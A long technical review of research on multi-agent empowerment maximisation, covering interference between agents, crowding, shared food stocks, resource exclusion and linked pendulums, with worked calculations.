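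Suppose a hall light has a switch at each end, one controlled by agent A and the other by agent B. The light is on when the switches are in different positions, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). A has one bit of control over the light if B leaves its switch alone, and none if B sets its switch by a coin toss. The light can carry only one bit, so the information that A and B put into it totals at most one bit.

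That limit applies to the agents' effective empowerment, but their empowerment, which counts what they *could* do, can add up to more. If both agents leave their switches alone, each has one full bit of empowerment, because each could control the light as long as the other did nothing. Once A starts switching at random, B has none. Two empowerment maximisers could therefore keep a total of two bits forever by never touching their switches, while two agents rewarded for effective empowerment would have to share one bit.

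If both agents can see a clock, A can use its switch on even ticks and B on odd ticks, which gives each half a bit. Without the clock, the best equal division is about 0.21 bits each, because each agent's activity obscures the effect of the other's.

Capdepuy and his colleagues sort channels into three classes according to what coordination adds:

- In a non-interfering channel, such as two separate lights with a switch each, each agent keeps full control whatever the other does. Coordination can only waste this freedom, since two agents that always do the same thing send one bit where they could have sent two.
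- In a weakly interfering channel, such as the hall light, coordination makes new divisions possible but does not raise the total.
- In a strongly interfering channel, coordination raises the total as well. An example is a vote between two people in which a coin toss settles any disagreement. Independent votes carry at most half a bit into the outcome, and votes that always agree can carry a whole bit.

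Taking turns also makes new combinations of rates possible in the vote, but it does not raise the rate each voter gets when they share equally. Each voter gets 0.16 bits by alternating and 0.19 bits if both vote at random every time.

Neither voter can be credited with the extra half bit in the vote. Two agents can always agree only if both follow a shared signal, and an observer who has seen that signal learns nothing more from their votes. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that the same holds for every channel in their model. For any given value of the signal, the two agents choose independently, so their own contributions cannot add up to more than they could without a signal. A single agent with two arms would keep the whole gain from coordinating them. Two agents that each value only their own control can use coordination to divide the total differently, but not to enlarge it. Their interests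 are therefore more opposed than those of the two discs in the string puzzle, which shared one objective according to the published formulas.

### Collisions on a line

Capdepuy and colleagues then applied the analysis to two agents on a row of tiles. The agents move at the same time and cannot share a tile. An agent that tries to step onto the other's tile stays where it is unless the other is moving out of the way. If both try to step onto the same empty tile, a coin toss decides which one gets it. The totals below are for both agents together, in bits.

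| Starting position | Left or right only | With "stay", uncoordinated | With "stay", coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| One tile apart | 2 | 2.92 | 3 |
| Two tiles apart | 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

Each coordinated total is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agents can reach. With three actions each, the agents have nine pairs of actions. When they are two tiles apart, all nine pairs lead to different positions, which gives $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. When they are touching, four of the nine pairs leave both agents where they were, so only six outcomes are distinct, which gives $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits. When they are one tile apart, they conflict only if both step into the gap. Coordinated agents avoid that pair and use the other eight, which gives three bits. Coordination adds less than a tenth of a bit when the agents are touching or one tile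 apart.

When agents can only move left or right, those that are touching or one tile apart are in the non-interfering class, even though they can collide, because their actions can still be inferred from a collision. For example, two touching agents remain in place only if each pushed against the other. Adding a "stay" action moves these agents to the strongly interfering class, because the same outcome then has several possible causes.

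Blocked movement may matter little to an agent that values empowerment. Suppose A stands immediately to the left of B and wants the tile that B occupies. If A can only move left or right, it keeps its full bit of empowerment even if B never moves, because moving left and trying to move right still lead to different results. If A can also stay still, it has one bit when B stays put and 1.58 bits when B steps away, so B's departure is worth 0.58 bits to A.

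Capdepuy and colleagues expect empowerment-maximising agents either to coordinate spontaneously or to move to places where they don't interfere with each other. But they calculated channel capacities and did not simulate agents choosing actions. Their analysis also gives both agents the same view of the result, whereas *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses an interference channel, in which each sender has its own receiver.

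### Obstacles as landmarks

Five years earlier, the same three researchers had reported that getting in each other's way could raise agents' empowerment. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv put two rigid L-shaped agents on an eight-by-eight grid whose edges wrapped round. Each agent moved one tile at a time, and a move failed if it would have made the bodies overlap. Each sensed its own position and between zero and six bits of the other's position, with some noise.

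Empowerment rose as the agents grew larger and as they sensed more about each other, but it fell once they were so big that they could hardly move. The agents benefited only if they could both collide with and sense each other. Capdepuy and colleagues concluded that interaction and shared information might give agents a natural drive towards collective behaviour. However, the effect was very small, with every value below 0.016 bits.

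It also depended on their use of "blind" empowerment, which assumes that the agent chooses its moves without knowing where it is. On a grid that wraps around, an agent that steps left from an unknown tile arrives at another unknown tile, so its later position carries no information about the step. An obstacle changes this, because an agent that has just tried to go left is more likely than before to be immediately to the right of the obstacle.

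Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, his doctoral thesis, took the effect apart in a simpler world. Agent A occupies one tile on a ring of six and can step left, step right or stay. Agent B never moves and fills between zero and five tiles. The rules give A these amounts of one-step empowerment, in bits, if its sensor shows both positions after the move:

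| Tiles B fills | A knows both starting positions | A knows neither |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

If A knows where everything is, it does best with the ring to itself and worse with each tile that B fills. A benefits from B's presence when it doesn't know where it is, unless B leaves it only one tile. If a lost A can take several steps, it can even use B deliberately to locate itself. Five steps to the right always leave A pressed against B, wherever A started, so A then knows its position relative to B.

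Constraint therefore helps in the L-shaped experiment mostly because it provides a landmark. B does nothing in the line world, and a wall would help A just as much. So the result gives an empowerment maximiser a reason to stay near something when it is lost, but not when it has a good map. This is much weaker than a reason to share space with other agents.

### Crowds that sense only each other

In their second experiment of 2007, Capdepuy and colleagues gave agents sensors that detected only other agents. The agents moved at random on a wrap-round grid of 100 tiles, and each counted the others in four directions, out to a distance of one, two or three tiles. The number of agents varied from almost none to almost 100. Empowerment was lowest at both extremes and peaked at an intermediate density. Blind empowerment peaked at the same density whatever the sensor's range, but when agents could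 choose their moves according to their current reading, the density at which empowerment peaked depended on the sensor.

A peak like this was almost certain with these sensors, because an agent alone has nothing to sense and an agent on a full grid can't move. The line-world results suggest that if the agents had also known their own positions, the emptiest grid would have been best for each of them.

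With sensors of this kind, all agents can nevertheless have high empowerment on a fairly crowded grid. In his thesis, Capdepuy searched for the arrangement of 50 agents on 100 tiles that gave them the most empowerment when each sensed only its immediate surroundings. The search produced a checkerboard, in which every agent had four free tiles around it. Each of an agent's five actions led to a different sensor reading, which gave it 2.32 bits of empowerment, the most that five actions allow. The agents did not find this pattern themselves, because the search chose their positions.

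In the third experiment, the agents did choose where to move. Capdepuy and colleagues put 1,000 of them on a 100-by-100 grid, each with a sensor that counted the agents in the seven-by-seven square around it. The simulation ran in rounds of a million moves. During each round, the program recorded which actions led to which readings, and at the end it calculated the empowerment associated with each reading. In the next round, every agent moved towards the reading with the highest empowerment. These moves changed how the agents were distributed, which changed the empowerment values and therefore the agents' moves in later rounds.

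The agents formed dense clusters. Some had a membrane-like ring of agents around them, and some pulsed between high and low density. In one run, tight clusters appeared rapidly at about round 60 and empowerment rose. The clusters later faded as agents began to move freely again, and a different structure formed after round 700. Every stable structure the researchers saw was temporary. No agent or group held on to territory, so this was not lasting resource capture.

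The agents may have been crowding one another out. Capdepuy repeated the experiment for his thesis with a more detailed sensor. Agents that moved at random had 0.40 bits of empowerment on average, and agents that each pursued their own empowerment had between 0.53 and 0.60. He then searched for a single behavioural rule that would give the whole population the most empowerment. When every agent followed that rule, they formed a single winding line across the grid and had 1.38 bits. According to Capdepuy, the selfish agents had less because they penned one another in. Each moved close to others while keeping some room for itself, and the others did the same.

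Selfishness may not account for the whole difference. The selfish agents looked only one step ahead and relied on values from the previous round, while a long search over complete behaviours produced the shared rule. A similarly long search for the best selfish behaviour might have narrowed the gap. The selfish agents were also better off on average than agents that moved at random, so crowding left them worse off only compared with what they could have had. Because Capdepuy pooled the statistics of all 1,000 agents, the averages do not show whether some agents gained at the expense of others. He also did not compare them with agents rewarded simply for having neighbours, which might have packed together just as tightly.

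### A bathroom, a well and a mountain

The thesis also includes small worlds that show who loses and why. In the bathroom problem, two agents, A and B, stand outside a bathroom that has room for one. Each can stay where it is or move in or out, but neither can enter while the other is inside. When both are outside, each has one bit, because it can enter or stay out. When A is inside, A still has one bit, because it can stay or leave, but B has zero bits, because it can only stay outside.

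Going in adds nothing to A's empowerment, but it makes A's one bit safe, since B could otherwise go in and leave A with nothing. Capdepuy concludes that a selfish agent should prefer to be inside. This is resource capture, as in the token example, but the reason is different. Red took Blue's tokens because each one gave it more options, while A takes the bathroom to protect the empowerment it already has. If A could rely on B to stay outside, or if it looked only at its present empowerment, it would have no reason to go in. Capdepuy likens such competition to a zero-sum game, but the bathroom case is worse than zero-sum, because B loses a bit and A gains none.

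In the well problem, by contrast, the agents have nothing to compete for. Either agent can climb into a well, but it can get out only if the other helps. An agent in the well has no empowerment, and the one outside has one bit, because it can help or not. Both are best off if both stay out. Capdepuy writes in his conclusion that selfish agents will work together to reach this state, but he notes in his analysis that if B is already in the well, A has no incentive to get it out. A has one bit of empowerment whether B is in the well or out of it. A longer horizon might give A a reason to help, because B could later rescue A.

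Capdepuy also calculated which Nash equilibria two selfish agents would reach if each kept adjusting its behaviour to the other's. In a Nash equilibrium, neither agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone. His competitive world has two states. A has most of the control over the next state in one, and B has most of it in the other. Suppose A is in charge and trying to stay in charge. If B goes along, A's choices take effect 80% of the time, which gives A 0.28 bits. If B resists, they take effect only 70% of the time, A has 0.12 bits, and B's chance of taking over at the next step rises from 20% to 30%.

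In the only equilibrium Capdepuy found, each agent resists whenever the other is in charge. Each then has about 0.06 bits on average, although about 0.15 bits each was possible. Resisting doesn't give either agent more time in charge, because each has control half the time whether both resist or neither does. It only makes the control less precise. Since the agents still have equal shares, checking only for dominance would miss this loss.

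In a matching world where the same state was good for both agents, Capdepuy found four equilibria, which gave each agent 0.16, 0.23, 0.44 or 0.50 bits. The highest is the maximum possible, so selfish maximisation can turn out well for both agents. But they can also settle in the worst equilibrium, with a third of that amount, and neither can get out by changing its behaviour alone.

Capdepuy's last and most complicated example is a mountain with six levels. An agent at the top can climb down to any level, so the top offers the most options. An attempt to climb succeeds one time in ten alone and seven times in ten with help from an agent on the level above. The best plan is for the agents to take turns, one climbing a level and then helping the other up. When Capdepuy optimised the two agents' behaviour together, each usually reached 1.55 bits of empowerment. When he optimised them selfishly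 and in alternation, they cycled through poorer solutions, such as 0.66 bits each with no coordination and 1.10 bits each with a little. These agents took nothing from each other. They had fewer options because they did not help each other, perhaps because helping brings a benefit only several steps later and their horizon was a single step. Capdepuy is not sure whether the horizon or his search method was the cause. He advises designers to make agents in competitive environments maximise a mixture of their own and others' empowerment.

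### Keeping away from a noisy neighbour

All these worlds are small and closed, whereas Salge, Glackin and Polani's two discs moved on an open plane. There the empowerment maximiser avoided a randomly turning neighbour but mostly ran into one that moved in a straight line. In a third condition, the second disc could not move. Salge and colleagues mapped the maximiser's empowerment over many starting positions in all three conditions. A fixed or predictable disc lowered it only slightly, by blocking the way to some places. An unpredictable disc lowered it much more, at starting positions from which the two might or might not collide.

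In some positions, contact helped the first disc. If the discs overlapped at the start, the collision pushed them apart and gave the first disc extra speed, so it could reach more places. Salge and colleagues compare this to starting a bicycle ride at the top of a hill. The benefit was smaller when the other disc moved at random, because the first disc could not predict where the push would send it.

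When an agent that maximises empowerment avoids a noisy neighbour, it leaves the space to that neighbour, which is the reverse of capture. A disc that moved erratically would end up with a clear area around it without seeking one. The effect depends on what the agent can predict, and Salge and colleagues point out that even a neighbour following a fixed routine could count as noise if the agent's model of it were poor. They also suggest that an agent with a longer horizon might do better to stay near an unpredictable neighbour for a while and learn how it behaves, because later contact would then reduce the agent's empowerment less. If collisions broke the agent's motors, it would avoid predictable neighbours too.

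The agents in this experiment also gave up little by keeping away, because one part of an empty plane is as good as another. The agents with the hall light have nowhere else to go. If B keeps flipping its switch at random, A can get its bit back only by stopping B or learning to predict it. In the closing chapter of his thesis, Capdepuy similarly predicts that if agents can learn models of one another, an agent maximising its empowerment would try to control the others to reach situations where its own control is high. None of his simulated agents could do this, because they reacted only to their current sensor reading or the current state of the world and had no model of what another agent would do next.

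## Three agents and one scarce resource

Four years after Capdepuy's thesis, Polani and his Hertfordshire colleague Christian Guckelsberger studied three empowerment maximisers sharing a food supply that could run out. Unlike a tile on a grid, food is gone once an agent takes it. In *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control* (2014), they gave the agents a model of their neighbours' behaviour and examined how an agent's expectations about the others affect what it eats and how long it lives.

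### The rules and the scarcity scale

The three agents take turns in a fixed order, and a round ends when all three have acted. They share a stock of between 0 and 12 units, which grows by a fixed amount each turn. On its turn, an agent either consumes two units or idles.

Each agent is dead, in need or satisfied, and all three start in need. An agent in need becomes satisfied if it consumes, and dies if it idles or finds fewer than two units. A satisfied agent stays satisfied if it consumes, and otherwise returns to being in need. An agent must therefore consume at least every second round to survive. Its sensor shows its own condition and the stock level, but nothing about the other two agents.

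To measure scarcity, Guckelsberger and Polani compare the food available with what the agents would eat if they consumed at every turn:

$$S = 1-\frac{r_0+T N g}{T N c}$$

Here $r_0$ is the initial stock, $g$ the growth per turn, $N$ the number of agents, $T$ the number of rounds and $c$ the size of a meal. If the stock starts at 12 and grows by one unit per turn for eight rounds, the three agents have 12 + 24 = 36 units available and could eat 48, so scarcity is 1 − 36/48 = 0.25. Scarcity is zero when everyone can eat all the time and one when there is no food.

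Agents that eat every second round need only half as much, but they need it at the right time. All three must eat in the first round, which takes six units. If the stock starts at two and grows by three during that round, one agent dies however frugal the others are. Guckelsberger and Polani list the scarcity in this case as 0.47, although their formula gives 0.46.

### Guessing what the others will eat

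Each agent counts its options $h$ rounds ahead, so it has to predict what the others will do. It first calculates how its own action would change its condition and the stock if it were alone, then adjusts the stock for growth and for what the other agents eat.

Guckelsberger and Polani gave the agents one of two initial guesses about those meals. Agents that expect greedy peers assume that the other two eat at every turn. Agents that expect parsimonious peers assume that each of the others eats with probability one half, because they cannot see whether a parsimonious peer is due a meal. When a prediction is wrong, the agent changes the probabilities involved by 0.1, so the initial guess has a lasting influence.

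The agent then compares eating and idling by their expected empowerment:

$$E(a\mid s)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathfrak{E}_h(s')$$

The sum is over the states $s'$ the agent might be in at its next turn, and $\mathfrak{E}_h(s')$ is the empowerment of $s'$ over a horizon of $h$ rounds. The agent picks the action with the higher value and has no preference if the two are equal.

Guckelsberger and Polani calculated the highest empowerment, in bits, that any starting condition and stock level could give an agent:

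| Scarcity | Horizon (rounds) | Expecting parsimonious peers | Expecting greedy peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.95 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 6 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.14 | 3.32 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The 3 bits in the top row follow from the rules. With no scarcity, the stock grows by six units per round and greedy peers eat four of them, so the stock stays level if the agent eats and rises by two if it idles. If the agent starts out satisfied with two units in the stock, then four rounds later it could be satisfied with 2, 4 or 6 units in the stock, in need with 4 or 6, or dead with 6, 8 or 10. That makes eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits.

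Three of those eight outcomes are deaths. They count as separate options because the state still includes the stock level after the agent dies. This does not make the agent seek death, because it compares the empowerment of the states it could be in next, and a dead agent has zero empowerment. But counting these deaths as options shows that the number of reachable futures depends little on whether those futures are good.

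### Eating, saving and giving up

When food was plentiful and an agent expected greedy peers, a horizon of one round left it undecided between eating and idling. With any longer horizon it ate constantly. Guckelsberger and Polani explain that the stock could only stay level or rise, so idling put the lower levels out of reach, while the ceiling of 12 limited how many levels remained above. A satisfied agent also had more options, with four reachable outcomes two rounds ahead compared with three for an agent in need. The constant eating did not deprive the other agents, because there was enough food for all three. Guckelsberger and Polani nevertheless call the strategy risk-seeking, since an agent that keeps the stock low may go hungry if the others eat slightly more than it expected.

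At a scarcity of 0.25, the agents' preference reversed. The stock grew by only three units per round, and an agent that expected greedy peers assumed they would eat four. It therefore predicted that the stock would fall by one unit if it idled and by three if it ate. High levels would not return once lost, which left more levels within reach from a full stock than from a depleted one. The agent's reward was the same as before, but it now favoured a fuller stock.

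At this level of scarcity, agents that expected parsimonious peers ate when the stock was high and saved when it was low. Agents with longer horizons started saving at higher stock levels because they foresaw the shortage earlier.

At 0.75, the stock started at 12 and did not grow. An agent that expected greedy peers and looked six rounds ahead predicted that, whatever it did, it would be dead and the stock would be empty. Its empowerment was therefore zero, so even when it was in need, it valued eating no more than dying at once. A short horizon could have the same effect. With six units left, for example, an agent looking one round ahead expected its own meal and the others' two meals to empty the stock. Its next action would then make no difference to what it sensed, so it placed no value on eating now.

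Guckelsberger and Polani call this behaviour suicidal and suggest matching the horizon to the time an agent could realistically survive. The option-preserving reward clearly causes this behaviour. An agent given one point for every round it stayed alive would always eat when it needed to, because even a doomed agent would score more by dying later. The indifference also makes it harder to claim that agents show restraint, since an agent that gives up leaves its food to the others though it has no reason to spare them.

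Agents that expected parsimonious peers coped better at 0.75. They still saw some difference between being satisfied and being in need, and with horizons of more than three rounds, they ate only every second round from the start. Saving food made more sense for them because they expected the others to leave some of it.

Guckelsberger and Polani conclude that agents seem to behave most efficiently when they assume their peers will do what is best for everyone. They add that the expectations with the longest predicted lives also gave the highest empowerment. This second claim is weaker than it looks, because the table's two columns measure different predictions. Agents that expect parsimonious peers have less empowerment at low scarcity partly because they model each meal as a coin toss, and empowerment subtracts that randomness. Guckelsberger and Polani also gave the agents their optimistic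 expectations rather than having them form their own.

### Who survived

Guckelsberger and Polani ran 50 simulations for every combination of 27 scarcity levels, eight horizons and the two expectations, 21,600 runs in total. After eight rounds, survival fell suddenly at a scarcity of 0.47, and the agents' expectations made only a small difference. After four rounds, agents that expected parsimonious peers survived much more often at scarcities above 0.47, and at 0.75 all three could still be alive even with a horizon of one.

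The rules explain much of this pattern. At scarcities from 0.25 to 0.44, the stock grows by one unit per turn. If all three agents tried to eat at every turn, they would soon empty it, and after that two units would be available only at every second turn. Because three is an odd number, each agent would find food in every second round, which is just enough to keep it alive. Guckelsberger and Polani write that any scarcity above zero endangers greedy agents, but in this range greedy agents would survive, only less comfortably. Survival in this range is therefore almost no evidence of whether the agents showed restraint.

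With two agents, by contrast, the order of turns would mean that the two units were always there on the same agent's turn. That agent would take all the food and the other would starve, although there would be enough for both to eat every second round. The agent taking the food could not see the other agent.

At 0.75 the stock holds six meals and never grows. Three agents that eat every round finish the food in the second round and die in the fourth. Three agents that eat every second round finish it in the third and die in the fifth. After four rounds, therefore, all the frugal agents are alive and all the greedy ones are dead, although the frugal ones live only one round longer. By the eighth round, both groups are dead. The actual agents did not behave so uniformly, but the large gap halfway through is probably partly due to when Guckelsberger and Polani counted.

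One agent *could* survive all eight rounds at 0.75, since that takes only four of the six meals. The other two would then get one meal each and die in the third round. An agent would have most to gain from capture in this kind of situation, but the agents in the experiment had hardly any means of attempting it.

### Food that nobody can keep

Economists would classify this stock as a common-pool resource. Users of such a resource find it difficult or impossible to keep one another out, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*). The paper's examples include fisheries and groundwater. If one user can fence off the resource, it becomes a private good, and its owner has a reason to use it sparingly because the owner alone will benefit later.

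Guckelsberger and Polani's agents could neither fence off the food nor store it. An agent could take only two units in a round, and those kept it satisfied only until its next turn. Agents with these limits can overuse a resource together, but they can hardly take control of it. Their restraint at moderate scarcity therefore shows that an empowerment maximiser may leave food in a shared stock when it can't store the food elsewhere.

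This restraint also depends partly on what the agents sensed. They sensed the level of the stock, so each level counted as a distinct future whether or not they would ever eat the food. If they had sensed only their own condition, they could have reached at most three outcomes (1.58 bits), and any stock that lasted until the horizon would have been as good as a fuller one. They would have had a reason to save food only when they foresaw going hungry. But sensing the stock does not always favour conservation. When food was plentiful, it gave the agents a reason to keep the level down.

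The agents also could not plan to starve one another. Guckelsberger and Polani note that an agent's empowerment may rise after a peer dies, because less food disappears. An agent could in principle cause this by eating a meal it did not need just before a hungry peer's turn. But its model predicted only how much the others would eat, not whether they were hungry or what would happen to them if they found nothing. It learned of a death only from the food left over afterwards. Guckelsberger and Polani propose letting agents perceive and affect each other as the next step, to study selfishness and altruism.

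The experiment also leaves out a kind of overuse common in nature. Its stock grows at the same rate whether it is full or empty, so agents that eat everything have to wait for more food but do not reduce the future supply. In Perolat and colleagues' simulation, apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby. An empty spot has a 10% chance per step of producing an apple when more than four others are close and a 1% chance when only one or two are. It has no chance when there are none, so agents that strip a patch lose it for the rest of the episode.

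### Adding a larder or a fence

A small change to the rules can lead agents that had held back to take the resource. In an invented variant, an agent can move any amount of food into a private larder on its turn, and its sensor shows how much the larder holds. In the bottom row of the table, scarcity is 0.75, the horizon is six rounds, and an agent that expects greedy peers has zero bits.

If an agent in need moves all 12 units into its larder, it has six meals. After six rounds, it could be satisfied with 0, 1 or 2 meals left, in need with 1, 2 or 3 left, or dead with anything from 2 to 6 left. These 11 outcomes amount to 3.46 bits. If it takes only its fair share of two meals, it will be dead after six rounds whatever it does, and it can only influence whether it leaves 0, 1 or 2 meals uneaten, which amounts to 1.58 bits. An agent that used to be indifferent to its own death now does best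 by taking everything and leaving the other two to starve.

Fencing off the whole stock would have the same effect. An agent that could do this would also have less need to hurry, because no other agent could eat what it left. It might then use the food very sparingly, and an observer who watched only the level of the stock would see an agent showing great restraint.

When food is less scarce, the value of a fence depends on how predictable an agent's peers are. At a scarcity of 0.25 and a horizon of four rounds, an agent alone with the growing stock could reach at most about eight outcomes, or three bits. An agent that expects greedy peers can already have 3.32 bits with them around, partly because their regular meals keep the stock away from its ceiling, so it would gain nothing from shutting them out. An agent that expects parsimonious peers has at most 2.14 bits, so a fence could give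 it up to about 0.86 bits more. It has more reason to exclude its peers because it cannot tell when they will eat. Much of that reason would disappear if its sensor showed whether they were hungry.

Storage can also have a milder effect, since an agent with reserves doesn't have to stay beside the source. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested an empowerment maximiser with a five-step horizon in their world of rooms and food, where each agent carried its own energy. It stood in the middle of a room, where it could reach the most places. Each time its energy ran low, it went to the food and then returned to the middle. Between trips, another agent could have used the food. Because stored energy was again capped, the agent had no reason to hoard.

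### Later experiments with storage and exclusion

Ji, Lin and colleagues ran the most ambitious test of storage so far in *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026). They trained empowerment maximisers in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Their method estimates empowerment from the number of distinguishable skills an agent can carry out from a given state. One policy moves the agent to states where many skills are available, and a second carries them out. They describe this as accruing power and then spending it.

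They chose the agent's inventory as its sensor but left out health, hunger and thirst, because an agent rewarded for control over its health might learn to damage it. The agent collected wood, saplings and other materials, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. It completed seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per attempt, whereas the best earlier agents driven by intrinsic exploration rewards had completed about 5.5. Early in training, it also learned to build a shelter out of plants and crafting tables, and it avoided or killed zombies and skeletons.

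Ji and colleagues compared this agent with one that earned a point for every step it survived. The second agent learned to stay alive but not to craft anything complicated. The comparison suggests that an option-preserving reward can make an agent accumulate more than it needs for survival, which Guckelsberger and Polani's rules did not allow. However, this result was largely due to the choice of sensor. When an agent's options are measured only by what its inventory could contain, it has to acquire things to have any options.

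The same paper includes a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball. When all the robot's own movements counted as part of the sensor, it went to the centre of the arena and stayed there. When only the ball's position counted, it went to the ball and stayed close to it. It might have got in the way of a second robot that needed the ball, but the arena had only one robot. The game of Crafter also had no other learning agents, and its zombies did not compete for wood.

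An agent might also crowd out others by changing a shared place, without taking anything away. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, empowerment maximisers rearranged a three-dimensional world of blocks, and agents with different bodies built recognisably different structures. A staircase that helps a climbing agent may block one that cannot climb.

The clearest experiment on exclusion used agents with an ordinary goal, collecting apples. Perolat and colleagues put 12 learning agents on a map and rewarded each for the apples it collected. In one version, only one agent could fire a beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. That agent learned to control a territory by driving the others out. It moved around less than they did, collected more apples and usually kept its own patch healthy, while the other 11 stripped much of the rest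 of the map. It used its apples sparingly while excluding the others, as the argument about private goods predicts, so a healthy stock is poor evidence that an agent is sharing it.

When all 12 agents could fire the beam, the layout of the map strongly affected how unequal their rewards were. Perolat and colleagues compared maps whose walled regions had one entrance, maps whose regions had several, and maps with no inner walls. Rewards were most unequal where a region had a single entrance, because the first agent to learn to guard it could take most of the apples there. If all the regions were equally productive, the other agents eventually caught up. If one region was richer than the rest, the agent that took it first kept its advantage throughout training.

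## Linked pendulums and a flock

In the apple game, the only agent with a beam could drive the others out because none of them could strike back. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (April 2026), Tristan Shah, Daniel Polani, Ilya Nemenman and Stas Tiomkin studied unequal strength in agents that maximise empowerment. They simulated two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, and then a flock of 125 agents. A much stronger pendulum tended to dominate the weaker one, while pendulums of similar strength could rise together. The flock split into two streams that moved in opposite directions.

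### Signal and interference

On a small grid, a program can calculate empowerment by listing every state an agent can reach. This doesn't work for a pendulum, whose angle varies continuously, so Shah and colleagues extended an approximation that Tiomkin and colleagues had developed for a single agent. The approximation assumes that actions are weak. For example, a motor might be able to nudge a pendulum but not lift it directly to the top.

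The program first simulates what would happen up to the horizon if no agent acted. It then calculates how much a small action by each agent, at each moment, would change what every agent senses at the end. This is called linearisation, because it replaces the true relationship between actions and results with a straight-line one. The matrix $G_{nm}$ holds the effects of agent $m$'s actions on agent $n$'s sensor, so $G_{nn}$ describes an agent's influence over its own future, and the other matrices describe how the agents disturb one another.

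Next, the program gives each agent a random pattern of trial actions, which the agent never carries out. The covariance matrix $S_n$ describes how large agent $n$'s trial actions are and how they vary together, and a power budget limits their total size. Unlike the two agents with the hall light, who watched the same lamp, each agent here has its own sensor. Its own trial actions are the signal, and everyone else's arrive as noise on top of the sensor's own noise, $Z_n$:

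$$V_n = Z_n+\sum_{m\neq n}G_{nm}\,S_m\,G_{nm}^{\top}$$

The agent's empowerment, in bits, compares the spread of its readings with and without the signal:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\left|G_{nn}\,S_n\,G_{nn}^{\top}+V_n\right|}{\left|V_n\right|}$$

The bars stand for the determinant, which measures the spread of several readings at once. If the agent senses only one number, the determinant is the variance of that number. Suppose the signal has a variance of 15 and the sensor's noise a variance of 1. The agent then has $\tfrac12\log_2 16$, or two bits. If a neighbour's trial actions add 4 to the noise variance, the agent has $\tfrac12\log_2(20/5)$, or one bit.

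Other agents' actions enter the formula through $V_n$, but their positions can also affect $G_{nn}$, because the simulation in the first step includes them. For example, a neighbour that pulls the tendon taut may weaken the effect of an agent's pushes even if the neighbour acts predictably.

### When no agent can gain by changing

An agent with limited power has to decide how to divide it among patterns of action. Engineers call the best solution water-filling, because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. Suppose an agent senses two independent quantities, and the noise relative to its influence is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. These values are the heights of the floor. Four units of power fill the vessel to a height of 4, so the agent puts three units into the first quantity and one into the second. With two units or fewer, it would put everything into the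 first.

Each agent's best pattern depends on the noise from the others, whose patterns depend on its own. The program therefore updates the agents in turn, repeatedly, until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own pattern. Wang (2025) explains in *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control* that this process reaches a unique equilibrium if the agents' interference is small enough compared with their influence over their own sensors and the background noise. With stronger interference, it may cycle or diverge.

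An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. Leshem and Zehavi (2009), in *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel*, analyse two radio links that can each use two frequency bands. Suppose each link's signal is 100 times as strong as the background noise, and a quarter of its power leaks into the other link's receiver. By their formulas, each link carries 3.33 bits if the two keep to separate bands. If one link spreads its power across both bands while the other stays in its own, the first carries 3.64 bits and the second 1.71. Both therefore spread their power, and each carries 2.23 bits. Two empowerment maximisers that each sensed two quantities could reduce each other's empowerment in the same way.

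This problem doesn't arise with the pendulums and the flock because each agent senses only one number. Its best plan is to put all its power into whichever pattern of actions moves that number most, and the others' noise doesn't change which pattern that is. In equilibrium, every agent therefore uses its full power, so the calculation treats each neighbour as a source of noise at full strength, even if the neighbour is keeping still.

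The equilibrium covers only the trial actions. Each agent chooses the real action that will most increase its own empowerment (or, if it is altruistic, another agent's) at the next step, assuming that everyone else will do nothing during that step. An egoistic agent therefore never considers that a rival might resist or give way. The agents also know the true equations of motion from the start and learn nothing from experience. If an egoistic agent ends up dominating, it has done so by repeatedly taking the step that looks best for itself, without planning to defeat the other agent.

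### The stronger pendulum

Maximising empowerment makes a pendulum stand on end because small pushes have the most effect when it is upright. Gravity brings a hanging pendulum back after a push, but carries an upright one further in the same direction. For a frictionless pendulum one metre long, a brief, slight push changes the angle 1.3 seconds later about 37 times as much when the pendulum is upright as when it is hanging. In Tiomkin and colleagues' simulation, a lone pendulum swung back and forth for about 13 seconds before it reached the top, then balanced there with tiny corrections. They left open whether several such agents would cooperate or come into conflict.

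Shah and colleagues gave each of their two pendulums a motor at its hinge and joined the tips with the tendon. Each agent sensed only its own angle and looked 1.3 seconds ahead, in steps of 0.01 seconds. The researchers varied each motor's maximum torque (turning force) across runs.

When one pendulum was much stronger, it tended to reach the top and stay there, while the tendon constrained the weaker one. When the two were similar in strength, both could rise, though in some cases neither did. No egoistic pendulum with a torque limit below about 0.5 rose. When both rose, each generally had less empowerment than a pendulum that dominated a much weaker neighbour.

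The formula suggests why, provided that a stronger motor also means a larger power budget. An upright pendulum is more sensitive both to its own pushes and to its neighbour's. In the earlier example, the signal had a variance of 15, the sensor's noise 1 and the neighbour's interference 4. Suppose standing upright multiplies both the signal and the interference by 100. The agent's empowerment then rises from 2 bits to 5.28 without the neighbour, but only from 1 bit to 1.12 with it, because the interference has grown as much as the signal.

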